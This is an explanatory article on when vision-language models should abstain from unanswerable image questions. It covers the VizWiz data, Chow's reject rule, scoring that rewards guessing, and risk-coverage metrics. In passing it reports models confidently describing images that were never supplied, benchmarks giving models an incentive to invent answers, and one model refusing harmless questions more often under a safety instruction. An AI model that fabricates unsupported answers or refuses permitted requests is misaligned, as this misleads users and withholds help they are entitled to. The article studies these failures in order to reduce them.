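# When vision-language models should decline to answer: abstention on unanswerable questions

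## Unanswerable questions and the option to abstain

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. VLMs are the core of multimodal assistants, which let a person send a photograph of a form, a rash or a road sign and ask a question about it. Some of these questions cannot be answered from the picture, for example because the photograph is too dark, the object is outside the frame, or the question assumes something false. Researchers call such questions unanswerable, and they say that a system abstains when it withholds an answer because it lacks sufficient evidence or knowledge.

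### From an image to an answer

A typical VLM has a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). It then refines the vectors so that each also reflects the rest of the picture, as the introductory text *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes. The connecting network converts them into the language model's format. In Qwen2.5-VL, a widely used open model family, the patch vectors then sit in the language model's context like the vectors of any other tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The model then generates text as it would from a plain-text prompt. It computes a probability for every possible next token, emits one, and repeats. No step tests whether the patches contain what the question asks for. The model generates "I can't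 tell from this photo" in the same way, and only if that reply outscores an ordinary answer.

Training could make it outscore one, but the usual training objective does little to bring that about. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. Under the standard loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability, the average gap between the two is exactly

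I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

Here H measures uncertainty, so the gap is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If nearly every banana in the training photographs is yellow, the gap is close to zero for questions about the colour of bananas, and ignoring the photograph barely raises the loss. Also, when every training example pairs a question with an image that answers it, the loss contains no term for a blank or mismatched image, so training does not directly shape how the model responds to one. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, similarly explained that an older generation of systems always answered because answering was correct in every training example. These arguments show that a model can ignore its images with little penalty from the loss, but not that any given model does so. The second argument,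 about missing examples, no longer applies once the training data includes unanswerable questions.

### How a question can be unanswerable

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, call a question answerable if the available evidence unambiguously supports at least one answer, and unanswerable otherwise. The definition depends only on the evidence, so improving the model does not make an unanswerable question answerable.

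A question is most clearly unanswerable when the image it refers to is missing. For example, a user might ask about "this X-ray" after the upload failed or without remembering to attach it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found that leading models often describe the missing image anyway, without expressing doubt. The paper calls this response a mirage and distinguishes it from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input that exists.

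An unrelated image also lacks the information needed to answer the question. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an exam question that asks at which archaeological site "this artifact" was found, paired with a picture of Pikachu. Most people would notice that mismatch. Ahmed and colleagues, who extend the term mirage to wrong images, worry more about a genuine image of the right kind that is not the one the user meant, such as another patient's scan. This case is hard even for people to judge, because the wrong scan may happen to show what the question asks about. Two annotators who labelled model responses to such inputs disagreed on 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images.

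A question can be unanswerable because the photograph is poor, even when it shows the right subject. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. One of the questions is "What type of soup is this?", and the people who tried to answer it agreed on "unsuitable image". Cropping can cause a similar problem. Davis gives the example of asking what kind of tree stands at the edge of a picnic photograph that shows only part of the trunk.

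A sharp, well-framed photograph may still lack the information needed to answer a question. In the same picnic scene, nobody can see whether the plastic pitcher with the red lid contains lemonade, and no photograph could show whether the woman in the centre has perfect pitch. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) sorts 926 unanswerable questions about unedited photographs by what was missing, allowing several labels per question. The relevant detail was too small or too coarse in 52% of them, hidden from view in 44%, cropped out in 11%, and illegible text in another 11%. In under 10%, the object was absent altogether. A language model wrote the questions, and 44% of the whole benchmark is about counting, so these shares partly reflect how the benchmark was built and are no guide to what users ask.

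A question with a false premise calls for a different reply. If a system is asked "What color is the horse?" about a picture without a horse, Davis argues that the best reply is that there is no horse in the picture. This avoids naming a color and also corrects the asker's mistake, whereas "I can't tell" would leave it uncorrected.

A question can also be unanswerable when the evidence is plentiful but contradictory. Madhusudhan and colleagues create such cases from real documents by adding captions that conflict with the content or by swapping units and currencies. Each piece of evidence would support an answer if the others didn't contradict it.

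It is harder to decide whether a model should abstain when a question has several good readings. In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (2019), Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari report that people who were asked what a photograph of a shop showed gave the answers "store", "shopping area" and "shopping cart". Asked "Where are the baby elephants?" about another image, people replied "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad". All three replies can be true at once, so it seems wrong to require abstention. Madhusudhan and colleagues count a question as unanswerable when competing answers are equally defensible, so their definition depends heavily on what counts as "competing". Ambiguity of some kind figured in 81.3% of the questions on which people's answers differed in the two datasets that Bhattacharya and colleagues studied, and a loose definition would class most of those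 questions as unanswerable.

The last kind of unanswerable question depends on the multiple-choice format. Miyai and colleagues deleted the correct option from multiple-choice questions, or replaced the whole list with options from another question. The image still provides enough information to answer the question, so they accept either a refusal to choose or an answer close to the deleted option.

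Some of these kinds can be detected from the question alone, such as the category error in "the weight of a color", an example from the benchmark paper *TRAPSBench* (2026). An all-black frame can be detected from the image alone. Most of the others can be detected only by comparing the question with the image, and the models tested in *TRAPSBench* caught them less often than they caught impossible wording.

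### Two reasons to abstain, and a third that is something else

Suppose someone photographs a medicine bottle and asks when it expires. If the date is on the back of the bottle, abstaining is sensible because the photograph doesn't show the answer, and the remedy is a new photograph. Abstaining is also sensible if the date faces the camera in small but legible print and the model tends to misread small print, because it will probably get the answer wrong. A better model, or a person with good eyesight, could answer from the same photograph. Davis assigns the reply "I don't think it's possible to tell" to the first case and "I can't judge" to the second, where somebody else perhaps could.

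In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) distinguish answerability from confidence. They write the answerability of a query x as a(x), which depends only on the query, and the model's confidence as c(x, y), which also depends on the response y. Kim, Song and Lim (2026) make the same distinction for images in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*. Confidence measures how strongly a model favours its answer, while answerability concerns whether the image and question contain enough information to justify one. They also warn against inferring answerability from visual dependence, because a model's answer may depend heavily on the image even when the image lacks the information needed to answer the question.

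The two reasons can lead to different decisions because a guess can be right. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four leading models kept, on average, 70–80% of their usual accuracy. A rule that considers only the chance of being right would allow many of those answers, although no evidence supported them. That may be acceptable for a quiz, but a radiologist who asks what a scan shows wants a report of that scan, not a statistically plausible guess about patients in general, even when the guess is correct.

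The two reasons for abstaining can overlap. UNK-VQA, the benchmark that Kim and colleagues used, lists "requires higher-level knowledge" as one of four reasons a question may be unanswerable, and the label covers 23.4% of the unanswerable questions in their sample. What counts as higher-level knowledge depends on who is answering. At least some of these questions seem to be unanswerable only to models that lack the knowledge, and a stronger model that answered them correctly would lose marks.

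In a safety refusal, the system declines because it judges the request harmful, even though the image may contain everything needed to answer. For instance, a user might share a clear photograph of a neighbour's door lock and ask for help breaking in. Wen and colleagues count such refusals as "abstention", on a third ground that they call human values. A narrower definition that excludes them works better for studying unanswerable questions, because a count that mixes the two kinds of refusal is a poor measure of whether a system detects missing evidence.

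*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested how far models separate refusing for lack of evidence from refusing harmful requests. Three open models received harmless but unanswerable questions, with one added instruction that varied. Instructions to refuse when the image gave too little evidence, or to refuse whatever "should not be answered", raised the refusal rate by 18 to 45 percentage points in every comparison. An instruction to refuse only harmful requests changed it by −2 to +13 points. The models therefore respond to the meaning of the instruction, though imperfectly. The smallest model shifted most under the safety instruction, refusing 10 to 13 points more often although nothing it saw was harmful. The large increases under the vague instruction, which did not mention evidence, are another reason for caution. In text-only language models,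 *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports that the two kinds of refusal share some internal structure, with features specific to each emerging in the final layers.

### VizWiz: unanswerable questions that nobody planned

Most collections of visual questions began with good photographs from the web, and the people or programs that wrote the questions could see or look up what was in them. Researchers who wanted unanswerable questions had to create them, for example by shuffling images and questions. The questions in VizWiz instead came from blind people using a phone application released in 2011. They took a picture, recorded a spoken question and received an answer from a remote helper or another service. Over four years, 11,045 users asked 72,205 questions. Gurari and colleagues kept those whose askers had agreed to share them, removed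 anything that might identify a person, and published 31,173.

They then collected ten new answers to each question from paid online workers, who could also reply "unsuitable image" or "unanswerable". For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the ten replies were one or the other. A stricter threshold would give a smaller share, but the rough size matters more than the exact figure, because these questions came from people who wanted to know something and did their best to photograph it. The questions with no answer in the picture include "When is the expiration date?", "Who is this mail for?" and "What type of pills are these?"

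The users could not have prevented this by taking more care, because a blind photographer cannot confirm that the label is in focus, that the light is sufficient or that no finger covers the lens. Blind users also cannot catch a wrong answer by looking, as a sighted person told that the soup is tomato could by glancing at the tin. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) gives this as its main example of why a system should sometimes abstain, since users with visual impairments probably cannot verify its answers.

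VizWiz covers some kinds of unanswerability much better than others. Poor image quality was a factor in 23.8% of the VizWiz questions that Bhattacharya and colleagues used to study disagreement, compared with 2.6% in VQA 2.0, a standard dataset built from web photographs. In the original VizWiz experiments, a classifier given only the image predicted unanswerability with an average precision of 64 out of 100, and adding the question raised this to 71.7. A system can therefore do fairly well on VizWiz by recognising bad photographs, even if it cannot tell when a sharp photograph lacks the information needed to answer the question.

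### A predictor and a selection function

The standard way to describe a system that may abstain splits it into two parts. Whitehead and colleagues write the input as x = (v, q), an image and a question. A predictor f produces an answer f(x) for every input. A selection function g produces 1 or 0 and decides whether the user gets to see that answer. The selective model h combines them:

h(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 1, and h(x) = ∅ (abstain) if g(x) = 0.

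Usually g compares a confidence score with a threshold, and the best threshold depends on how serious errors are. Under this notation, g may be a separate program that uses the model's probabilities, or the VLM may both answer and decide whether to abstain, writing "I can't tell" when it does.

Crossing the system's decision with the state of the evidence gives five outcomes, the same five that Madhusudhan and colleagues use for scoring.

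| | System answers | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports an answer | Right answer, or wrong answer | False abstention |
| Evidence supports no answer | Answer to an unanswerable question | Correct abstention |

Some responses do not fit a single category, so Suresh and colleagues needed an extra label for replies that contain refusal language but still attempt an answer.

The false abstention cell also combines two different situations. The table counts any abstention on the medicine bottle question as an error if the date was legible. But if the model would have misread the date, abstaining protected the user from a wrong answer, whereas if it would have read the date correctly, the user only missed out on a right one. An evaluator can distinguish these situations when f and g are separate, because f(x) exists even when g suppresses it. A VLM that just writes "I can't tell"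 leaves no suppressed answer to inspect.

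## The best rule for when to abstain

A selection function's threshold sets the balance between wrong answers and missing ones, so the best threshold depends on how bad each is for the person asking. C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation solved the basic problem in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters.

### Chow's rule

The machine in Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) had one channel for each character and another for rejection, because worn print sometimes made a character hard to identify. Chow weighted the consequences of the machine's decisions and derived the design with the lowest expected loss.

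The same calculation works for a VLM. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer costs c, and abstaining costs d. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering yields on average

p − (1 − p)c,

while abstaining yields −d. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when p − (1 − p)c ≥ −d, which rearranges to

p ≥ (c − d) / (1 + c).

When abstaining neither gains nor loses points, the threshold is c/(1 + c). It is 0.5 if an error loses as many points as a right answer gains (c = 1), 0.8 if c = 4, and 0.9 if c = 9. At c = 9, a system should therefore withhold an answer that has an 85% chance of being right, because in 100 such cases the 85 right answers would gain 85 points and the 15 errors would lose 135.

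Abstaining often carries a penalty, d. A blind person alone in a kitchen with an unidentified tin loses something when the system doesn't answer. If the penalty for an error is c = 4, raising d from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold for answering from 0.8 to 0.6. The penalty for abstaining can also be negative, because a response such as "The date isn't on this side, please turn the bottle" may help the user a good deal. With c = 1, lowering d from 0 to −0.5 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. If the penalty for abstaining is at least as large as the penalty for an error, the threshold is zero or lower, and the system should always answer.

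This version treats all errors as equally bad. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, trace it to a paper Chow published in 1970 and also give the general form, in which the loss depends on both the true answer and the system's answer. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss exceeds the loss from abstaining. For example, someone with a nut allergy photographs a food packet, and the model gives "no nuts" a probability of 0.85 and "contains nuts" 0.15. Suppose the loss is 20 for a wrong "no nuts", 1 for a wrong "contains nuts", and 0 for a right answer. The expected loss is then 0.15 × 20 = 3 for "no nuts" and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for "contains nuts". "Contains nuts" is therefore the better answer, although it is less probable, and abstaining is better than either if its loss is below 0.85. A threshold on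 the model's highest probability would not take into account that one error is worse than the other.

### Fixing the risk or the coverage instead

People who deploy a system may be unable to put numbers on c and d. As Franc and colleagues point out, the two costs are sometimes measured in different physical units. A hospital might have to compare missed fractures with minutes of a radiologist's time. It may find it easier to set a limit on either coverage, the share of questions the system answers, or selective risk, the error rate among those answers. It can then seek the highest coverage with a selective risk of, say, 5% or less, or the lowest selective risk with a coverage of, say, 80% or more. Chow's 1957 paper included a version of the second problem, minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate.

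Franc and colleagues proved that both constrained problems have solutions of the same form as the cost-based one. The system picks the best answer to each question, gives it if the expected loss is below some threshold, and abstains if the loss is above it. To see why when coverage is fixed, suppose a system answers a question with a 30% chance of error and abstains on an equally common one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two decisions lowers the risk without changing coverage, so the original system was not optimal. No such swap can improve a system that answers the questions with the lowest risk first.

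The resulting threshold can be surprisingly loose. Suppose selective risk is limited to 5% and there are 100 questions, of which 50 have a 1% chance of error, 30 have a 10% chance and 20 have a 40% chance. Answering the first two groups produces 3.5 expected errors in 80 answers, or about 4.4%. Because this is below the limit, the solution with the most coverage also answers some of the questions in the worst group. Each of those answers has a 40% chance of being wrong, even though the overall selective risk stays within 5%.

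Every target risk also implies a cost for errors, even if no one chose that cost. Franc and Prusa give the explicit relation between the two in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*. In the example, the system is willing to answer when p = 0.6, which under Chow's rule (with d = 0) corresponds to c = 1.5. That threshold is too low for a hospital that regards an error as nine times as important as a right answer, even if a 5% risk sounds reassuring. The implied cost also depends on which other questions are included. If the 50 easy questions were removed, no set of answers could meet the 5% limit, and the system would have to abstain on everything. With fixed costs, its decisions about the remaining 50 questions would stay the same.

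The example also shows when an optimal rule has to randomise. The limit allows the model to answer, on average, 10/7 of the 20 questions in the worst group, but all 20 are equally risky, so no threshold can separate them. The optimal rule therefore answers each with probability 1/14. Randomisation matters only when a positive share of questions falls exactly at the threshold, as could happen with a model that reports its confidence in round numbers. If the risks vary continuously, ties have probability zero. In the cost-based problem, ties don't matter because answering and abstaining then have the same expected value. In the example, a designer who dislikes randomness could abstain on all 20 questions and stay within the limit, losing only 1.4 percentage points of coverage.

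Franc and colleagues' result holds for any fixed predictor, including a poor one, and requires only a score that ranks questions correctly by risk. Designers can then set the threshold using labelled examples, even if the scores are not probabilities. If they compute the threshold directly from c instead, the scores must be accurate probabilities, so that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Similarly, if a VLM is overconfident mainly about counting, designers could require a higher score on counting questions.

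### When the question may have no answer

The derivation of Chow's rule uses the probability of being right and ignores the reasons an answer might be wrong. For a VLM, it helps to separate them. Let u be the probability that the question is answerable from the image, and a the probability that the model's answer is right given that it is answerable. If every answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong, then

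p = u × a.

This is just the definition of conditional probability, so it does not assume that the two factors are independent.

Suppose the photograph of the medicine bottle probably includes the expiry date (u = 0.7) and the model reads dates well (a = 0.95). The product is 0.665. At c = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so the system should answer, for an average gain of 0.33. At c = 4 the threshold is 0.8, and the system should abstain, because answering would lose 0.675 on average.

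If the designers trained the confidence score only on answerable questions, it can be perfectly calibrated on that data and still estimate only a. The score for this photograph is then 0.95, and the system answers at both values of c. At c = 4, the designers would expect an average gain of 0.75 from such answers, but users would get the loss of 0.675. Raising the threshold is a poor remedy, because a threshold of 0.96 would block this answer but also every answer with a = 0.95 to questions that are certainly answerable.

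A more capable model would not help either. Even with a = 1, the product is 0.7, still below 0.8. The same arithmetic applies to VizWiz, where about 28.6% of the questions had no usable answer. A system that answered every answerable VizWiz question correctly, but could not tell which ones were answerable, would have p ≈ 0.714 for every question. It should answer everything at c = 1 and nothing at c = 4. To be useful at c = 4, it would need at least some ability to detect unanswerable questions.

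The product u × a is sufficient only if both kinds of error cost the same. Let a misreading cost c₁ and an answer without evidence cost c₂. With free abstention, the system should answer when

u·a − u(1 − a)c₁ − (1 − u)c₂ ≥ 0.

If we consider inventing a date worse than misreading one, we might set c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 4. When u = 0.7 and a = 0.95, the left side is −0.57, so the system should abstain. When u = 0.95 and a = 0.7, the product ua is still 0.665, but the left side is +0.18, so the system should answer.

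In the general literature on rejection, Hendrickx et al. (2024) make a different distinction in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, between ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the prediction is uncertain, and novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, study the best strategy when novel inputs may occur. Neither category quite fits the medicine bottle. A sharp photograph of its front may look like thousands of training images, so a novelty detector may not flag it. The predictor may still give some date a high probability, so the prediction need not be uncertain either.

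### Right answers and supported answers

The formula p = u × a assumed that an answer to an unanswerable question is always wrong. In practice it may be right by luck, or because the wording gives it away. The expiry date exists even if the photograph does not show it, and a banana in an all-black picture was probably yellow. Let k be the probability that a guess is right when the image does not support an answer. The full probability of being right is then

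p = u·a + (1 − u)·k.

Guesses of this kind are right often enough to matter. Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial models on questions from ten domains, including chest radiographs, documents and video frames. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of the five models answered correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain. Counting a success by any of the five models overstates what a single model can do, but the range across domains shows how much k must vary with the kind of question.

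If k = 0.6 in the medicine bottle example, p rises from 0.665 to 0.845, which is above the threshold for c = 4. The model should now answer about a photograph on which it should previously have abstained, only because it has become better at guessing about bottles it cannot see. In the extreme case, the image is blank, u is zero and p equals k. A model that can guess the colour of bananas with 95% accuracy should then answer for any c up to 19.

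Chow's rule is correct here because it maximises the payoff it was given, which rewards right answers however they are reached. Anyone who objects to the result has to change the payoff. One alternative is to give 1 only for an answer that is both right and supported by the evidence, and to deduct c for every other answer, including lucky guesses. The derivation is otherwise the same, with u × a in place of p, and k drops out of the formula. Ahmed and colleagues take this side, training models to decline based on "whether the input supports the question, not the expected correctness of a guess".

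The strongest reason for rewarding only supported answers is that someone else will use the answer as evidence. Suppose 10% of the patients sent for a certain scan have a fracture, and a careful reader of the scans is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a fracture. If that reader reports "no fracture", the chance of a fracture falls from 10% to about 1.2%. A model that never received the scan and always answers "no fracture" is also right 90% of the time. But the doctor could make the same guess without the model, and its report leaves the chance of a fracture at 10%. A doctor who mistakes the guess for a reading of the scan will be far too confident, and the model will miss every fracture. At c = 4, Chow's rule still permits the guess, because its 0.9 probability of being right is above the threshold of 0.8.

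Ahmed and colleagues point out that a person or program checking a radiology report, an invoice field or an agent's action often hasn't seen the model's input. The checker then has only the output to show whether evidence was missing, and a plausible guess hides that.

Rewarding a model for correctness makes more sense when the user wants its best guess and knows that it is a guess. Someone choosing between two unlabelled tins for dinner may prefer "probably tomato" to no answer, since opening the wrong tin does little harm. Penalising every unsupported guess would take that help away.

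"Supported" is also hard to define. A photograph of the Eiffel Tower does not show when the tower was finished, but a model that answers "1889" is not at fault, because the picture identifies the tower and general knowledge supplies the date. So an answer should count as supported when the image and general knowledge together settle it. For the unseen banana, general knowledge gives only a likely color, and that particular banana could be green. These two examples are clear enough, but questions about a typical product or a common type of building will fall close to the line.

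Support is also harder to score than correctness, because it requires a judgement about the image and not just an answer key. Ahmed and colleagues avoid most of this work by replacing the right image with a wrong one from the same domain, which makes nearly every question unanswerable. They audited 3,000 of these training pairs and found only 2 in which the wrong image plausibly showed what the question asked about. This method doesn't work for a sharp, relevant photograph that lacks the detail asked about.

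A system need not always choose between answering and abstaining. If a user asks about the date on a tin and it is not visible, the system can say so and add that such tins usually keep for a couple of years. The user then gets a guess and knows that it is a guess. Scoring schemes with only three outcomes (right, wrong and abstain) have no category for this reply.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

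Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". In the notation of Chow's rule, c and d are both zero, so the threshold is zero and the model should always answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), most of them at OpenAI, argue in the *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this scoring is one reason language models still invent facts. They prove that, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, because abstaining always scores 0 and at least one answer has some chance of scoring 1.

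They checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine use this all-or-nothing grading. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without images. The model o4-mini answered nearly everything, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks first, although it made almost four times as many errors. Based on these figures, any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would reverse the ranking.

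The paper proposes choosing a threshold t and penalising each error by

t / (1 − t).

This is Chow's rule read backwards. Putting c = t/(1 − t) into the threshold c/(1 + c) gives

[t/(1 − t)] ÷ [1/(1 − t)] = t.

A threshold of 0.5 therefore requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, a threshold of 0.8 a penalty of 4, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier preprint, mistakenly gives 2 for a threshold of 0.75. Giving 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same incentive, because it only multiplies every score by the same positive number and then adds a constant. Small penalties may have no effect. With four options, the most probable one always has a probability of at least 0.25, so a penalty of 1/3 or less never makes abstaining the better choice.

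Kalai and colleagues cite Chow and call error penalties a classic approach. They add a proposal to state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on. To test the idea, they gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 a simple safeguard against invented answers. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. When the question did not mention scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for instance, fell from 0.71 to 0.61, although its score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.43 to 0.52. When the question stated the rubric, the safeguard improved the scores at every penalty tested, including zero, though at zero the researchers changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never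 abstained.

The experiment suggests that developers would adopt the safeguard if they compared scores under an open rubric, but not if they compared accuracy. It does not test whether a model trained under the new scores would invent less. Stating a penalty was also not enough to produce good decisions. The four models without the safeguard abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

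The proof assumes that some answer other than an abstention would earn the point. If a benchmark contains unanswerable questions and gives a point for recognising them, abstaining can be the best choice even without a penalty. But the incentive to abstain is weak, because the model still scores best by answering whenever u × a is greater than 1 − u. In the medicine bottle example, u × a is 0.665 and 1 − u is 0.3, so answering gives the better expected score, although a user with c = 4 would want the model to abstain.

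The other qualification is that Kalai and colleagues' penalty depends on whether the answer is right, so a model that can guess correctly without the image more often than t still scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. The penalty discourages less accurate guessing, but to discourage well-informed guesses about missing images as well, the benchmark has to grade whether the image supports the answer.

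### Who should set the cost of an error

Whitehead and colleagues make c, the penalty for a wrong answer, depend on the deployment, and they report results for c = 1, 10 and 100 in their own scoring of visual question answering. That leaves open who in the deployment should choose the value. The same blind user may ask about a soup tin and then a pill bottle, and the stakes of those questions are so different that a single value for the whole product will be wrong for at least one of them.

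Kalai and colleagues offer a partial solution for benchmarks, which is to state the threshold explicitly. They concede in the preprint that an ideal penalty would reflect real harms, and that setting one is impractical because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. But they argue that an explicit threshold allows objective grading even if it is arbitrary or random. One model may then be the best at every threshold, because it can adapt to each. If the threshold is unstated, a model has to balance boldness against caution, and developers will disagree about the right balance.

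This answers the question for examiners but not for users, who rarely state a threshold when they ask something. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a stated rubric are closer to real use. They also note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, with a right answer better than no answer and no answer better than a wrong one. That ranking requires c to be positive but doesn't otherwise constrain it. If abstaining carries no penalty, the threshold could be 0.01 or 0.99.

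In a product, the developer sets c by default, and the developer's interests differ from the user's. An unhelpful refusal is obvious at once and may drive customers away, while a confident wrong answer may go unnoticed. This is a reason to let users, or the organisations serving them, raise the threshold, and to set a higher default for subjects such as medicines.

Setting c too high can lose less per question than setting it too low, but it isn't always safer. Suppose the true penalty for a wrong answer is 4 points. A system built for c = 1 answers some questions with p as low as 0.5, where answering loses 1.5 points on average compared with abstaining. A system built for c = 9 wrongly abstains when p is between 0.8 and 0.9, giving up at most 0.5 points on average each time. The second system can still do worse overall if most questions fall in that range.

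## Measuring the trade-off between errors and answers

Developers who don't know how much an error will harm their users can still report how a system performs at every threshold. Each threshold gives a coverage and a selective risk, and plotting risk against coverage produces the risk-coverage curve.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, supplied the definitions that most later work uses. Their selection function g(x) can take any value from 0 to 1, which is the probability that the system answers input x. Coverage is the average of g over all inputs. If ℓ is the loss from an answer (1 if wrong, 0 if right), selective risk is

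E[ℓ · g] / E[g].

When g is always 0 or 1, this is just the error rate among the answers given.

They also asked how much coverage is possible with no errors, in the idealised case where one of the learner's candidate rules is exactly right. The best strategy is to answer only when every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. With a finite set of rules, the system abstains less as the training data grows. With an infinite set, such as all linear classifiers, a system that must never err has to abstain on everything for some distributions of data. No such perfect rule is available for photographs and free-form questions, so researchers measure the curve on test data. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to deep networks with a method that takes a trained network and a risk level chosen by the user. On ImageNet,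 a standard collection of labelled photographs, the method answered for almost 60% of images and guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, that the true label would be missing from the network's top five guesses for at most 2% of those answered.

### A curve from ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and we sort the answers from most to least confident. All are right except the 4th, 7th, 9th and 10th. If the model gives only the answers whose confidence is above a threshold, lowering that threshold adds the answers one at a time, in this order.

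| Answers given | Newest answer | Coverage | Wrong so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | Right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | Wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | Right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | Right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | Wrong | 70% | 2 | 28.6% |
| 8 | Right | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | Wrong | 90% | 3 | 33.3% |
| 10 | Wrong | 100% | 4 | 40% |

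The greatest coverage with a risk of no more than 20% is 60%. Risk does not rise steadily, so a designer who stopped at the first threshold that exceeded the limit would choose 30%. Coverage can also be sensitive to the limit. Here a limit of 15% allows 30% coverage, and a limit of 25% allows 80%. A larger test set makes the curve smoother, but its left end still depends on a handful of errors at very low risks.

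The table assumes that no two answers have the same score. Ties are common when a model outputs its confidence on a coarse scale, such as 1 to 5, and the order of tied answers in the data file could then change the result. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, avoids this by using the expected risk under a random order within each tied group. If the 4th, 5th and 6th answers above were tied, the risk at 40% coverage would be 8.3% instead of 25%. A real system could reach 40% coverage only by choosing one of the three at random.

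### Summarising the curve in one number

Coverage at a fixed risk and risk at a fixed coverage suit a buyer who has already chosen a limit. Researchers who compare methods for general use often prefer the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), for which lower is better. AURC is the average of the selective risks after 1, 2, ..., N answers, where N is the number of test questions. For the ten answers above, AURC is 0.189.

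That number is hard to interpret alone, because a model with more errors has a larger area even if its confidence scores are perfect. Putting the six right answers first would give 0.113, and a random order would give 0.4 on average. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a rescaling that sets the perfect order to 0 and the random average to 1, which gives the example a score of 0.26.

The area depends most on the errors made with high confidence. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) rewrites AURC as a weighted count of errors, in which an error at position r, counting from the most confident answer, has the weight

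1/r + 1/(r + 1) + ... + 1/N.

With ten answers, an error ranked first adds 29 times as much to the area as an error ranked last. In the example, the error ranked fourth accounts for 58% of the area.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weighting is excessive and can put systems in the wrong order. Suppose two systems each give ten answers, ranked from most to least confident. System A's errors are in places 1, 8, 9 and 10, and system B's are in places 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. A is more accurate (60% against 50%), and a randomly chosen right answer outranks a randomly chosen wrong one slightly more often in A (75% of the time against 72%). Yet B has the better (lower) AURC, 0.297 against 0.358, because A's most confident answer is wrong.

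Traub and colleagues trace the problem to the denominator of selective risk, which is tiny at low coverage. They replace it with generalised risk, the share of all questions, answered or not, that receive a wrong answer. In the ten-answer example, generalised risk is 10% at 60% coverage, because one question in ten has received a wrong answer. The area under the new curve (AUGRC) is

(1 − r) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²,

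where a is the accuracy at full coverage and r is the probability that a right answer outranks a wrong one. This is half the probability that two randomly drawn answers are both wrong, or that one is wrong and outranks the other, which is right. It lies between 0 and ½, and it always improves when a or r improves and the other stays the same. For systems A and B it is 0.14 and 0.195, so A now wins. The ten-answer example scores 0.12.

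When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, AURC rated one method above another despite its lower accuracy and worse confidence ranking. The other method made 446 errors, but a few made at very high confidence were enough to give it the worse rating. Those images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may magnify the effect of labelling errors.

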